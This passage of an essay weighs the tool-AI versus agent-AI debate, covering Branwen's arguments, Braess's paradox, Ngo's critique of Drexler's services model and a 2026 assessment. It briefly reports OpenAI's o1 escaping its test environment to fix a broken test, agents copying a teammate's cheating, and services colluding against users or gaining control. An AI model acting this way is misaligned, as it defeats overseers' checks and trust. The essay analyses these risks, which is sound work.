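Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed that last point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that he later expanded. He argues on economic grounds that agents are more useful than tools, and on technical grounds that they are more intelligent.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job becomes

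1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of them for human review. AI that works 100 times faster cuts the other nine hours to about five minutes. The job is now nine times faster, but the reviewer takes up 92% of the time. Further improvements to the AI can never make it more than ten times faster, so the obvious way to save time is to remove the reviewer.

Branwen's best historical example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now mainly help prepare openings.

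It took several years for products on the market to prove him right. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes an earlier forum judgement that both camps had been "fairly wrong", because single models had become much more general than the tool camp expected but were still "extremely non-agentic". That was true of GPT-4 but not of the agents that OpenAI, Meta and others now sell to consumers. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, companies are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

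Amdahl's law also shows where the pressure to remove people is weak. If developing a drug takes ten years and human decisions account for four weeks of that, removing the people would save less than 1% of the time, because most of it is spent waiting for results from cells and patients. The argument for removing people is strong in share trading and online errands, but much weaker in medicine, where mistakes also have serious consequences. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change, though he expects the pressure to remain.

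### Do agents learn better?

Branwen's technical argument, which is more original, is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it measures at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand measurements to locate the melting point to within a degree or so. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range and halve that range every time. Ten measurements are then enough, because 2^10 is 1,024.

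He finds the same advantage at every level of AI. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose the most informative examples, and an automated designer can choose the network's structure. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never occur in human games.

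He adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool and sometimes do better, since it can always decide to do nothing but answer questions. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also concerns only what an agent could achieve. People who want a tool for safety need assurance that the system will not act, and an agent's ability to refrain doesn't provide it.

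Much of what Branwen lists is not the kind of agency that worries people. Language models use "attention", a mechanism that gives some words more weight than others, but GPT-4 used it and still produced output only when prompted. GPT-4's exam results also came mainly from training to predict text that people had collected, so a model that did not choose its own data became much more capable than his argument would suggest.

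Later progress fits Branwen's view better, since models improved greatly at mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning. But they can practise in a sealed environment where a program such as Lean checks their attempts. Drexler's separation of learning from use therefore applies, because a developer can train a model by trial and error and then release a fixed version with no access to anything else. This makes Branwen's argument a good reason to let AI act during training, but a weaker reason to let it act in the world.

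Behaviour learned in training can still carry over into use. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A developer can use such a model as a tool but can't assume that it will behave like a conventional one such as Google Maps.

A tool could also become an agent by giving honest advice. *Tools want to become agents* describes a case in which someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone the owner could hire, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. This problem affects a service that plans how to run a company, but not one that only scores molecules. To keep such a planning service a tool, its owner would have to turn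 down what looks like the best available advice.

### When narrow systems interact

Services that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Branwen points out that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, can make traffic worse by giving each driver their own best route. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app finds a shortcut that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. Everyone now uses both narrow roads, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver gains by switching back to a wide road, because that journey would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

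This effect is called Braess's paradox. The app has no goal beyond finding routes and makes no mistake for any individual driver, yet everybody loses 15 minutes. If its developers measure only whether each driver got the fastest available route, they may never notice the delay.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was more worried that a collection of services would come to behave like an agent. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with a unified system. Many tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, to write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. If many services needed the same basic abilities, it would also be more efficient to build them once,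 in a single system.

Ngo then describes how AI could replace people. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might connect its services into one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. An overseer would also have to monitor long plans and choose which services to use. It would need broad knowledge and planning ability, so it could itself become the dangerous general agent, able to use all the other services.

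Ngo's later essay, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, considers dangers that don't require AI to have goals. A small elite could use AI to keep power indefinitely, because it would need fewer people to enforce its rule. Narrow systems trained on people's reactions could become very good at emotional manipulation, which could be used in mass propaganda or against particular politicians. New weapons could make war between great powers more likely. If a single AI system ran a whole electricity grid, one bug could shut the grid down, though Ngo expects ordinary precautions to deal with that.

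Ngo also expected powerful narrow AI to help humanity steer its future. In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, agreed but thought human reasoning would still lose influence relative to automated reasoning. Organisations that pursue easily measured goals tend to be more successful, so they gain more resources. For example, a news site that maximises clicks may outgrow one that tries to inform its readers, although nobody decided that clicks matter more. Christiano added that if anything that steers the future counts as an agent, then he was talking about agents. The word "narrow" therefore needs care, because a system with one simple task may still shape much of what happens.

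### Drexler's replies

Drexler accepts that a collection of services could be unsafe. He writes in his report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and calls for research into how connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a company-wide system with an unlimited goal would be dangerous, and considered this threat more relevant than others.

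Drexler disagreed that unified systems would work better. He doubted that the best way to get witty conversation and skilful driving was to train one system to do both. A component trained on human behaviour in general could warn a car about children chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. He expected developers to build such components separately and connect them.

To stop services from conspiring against their users, Drexler would have several compete to propose solutions while others competed to find flaws. The services would have different knowledge and roles, and the critics would keep no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not build up trust or trade favours.

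This is a sensible defence against deliberate collusion, but failures can also spread without agreement. Agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheating because they had seen a teammate get away with it, and an AI reviewer reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

### The forecast and the AI of 2026

OpenAI published GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4, a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his general model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build. He also conceded that general agents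 might be easier to build than he had thought.

Ngo's prediction that shared abilities would favour a single system has held up better than Drexler's expectation of separate ones. Language models learn about playgrounds and roads together, so developers don't have to connect a separate component for each. Drexler answers that "generality facilitates specialization", because developers can adapt a general model to a focused role with fine-tuning or a prompt.

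Teams of agents now commonly run on the same model with different instructions. For example, a company may have one agent plan a program, another write it and a third review it. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, Lean checked the proof and was the clearest example of the kind of specialised service Drexler had in mind.

| Part of Drexler's picture | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
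| AI services help to develop new AI | Came about: earlier models helped to supervise Astra's training |
| Learning is separate from use | Mostly holds: parameters stay fixed after release, though agents can keep notes |
| Different workers do different parts of a job | Holds, but the workers are often copies of one model |
| Each task is bounded | Holds for a proof or a program, less so for always-on assistants such as OpenAI's dots |
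| Each service is a separate specialised system | Mostly did not come about, except in fields such as proteins, weather and driving |
| General agents offer little extra value | Wrong as a forecast of what companies would build and sell |

Using one model for every role weakens the checks that Drexler relied on. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that fail in the same places, all three miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed. Real teams probably fall between these two figures, and a company can't tell where without measuring how often its reviewers make the same mistakes. Drexler suggests making copies more diverse through different training and prompts.

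The boundaries between roles are also weaker than Drexler intended, because a general model keeps its other skills whatever its role. Its operator can partly restore them by withholding an email account, a network connection and memory of earlier jobs, but the economic pressure Branwen described gives operators a reason to relax these restrictions.

Drexler still saw no persuasive argument for building powerful single agents when teams of task-focused ones could do the same work. He thought companies would probably build the single agents anyway. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.
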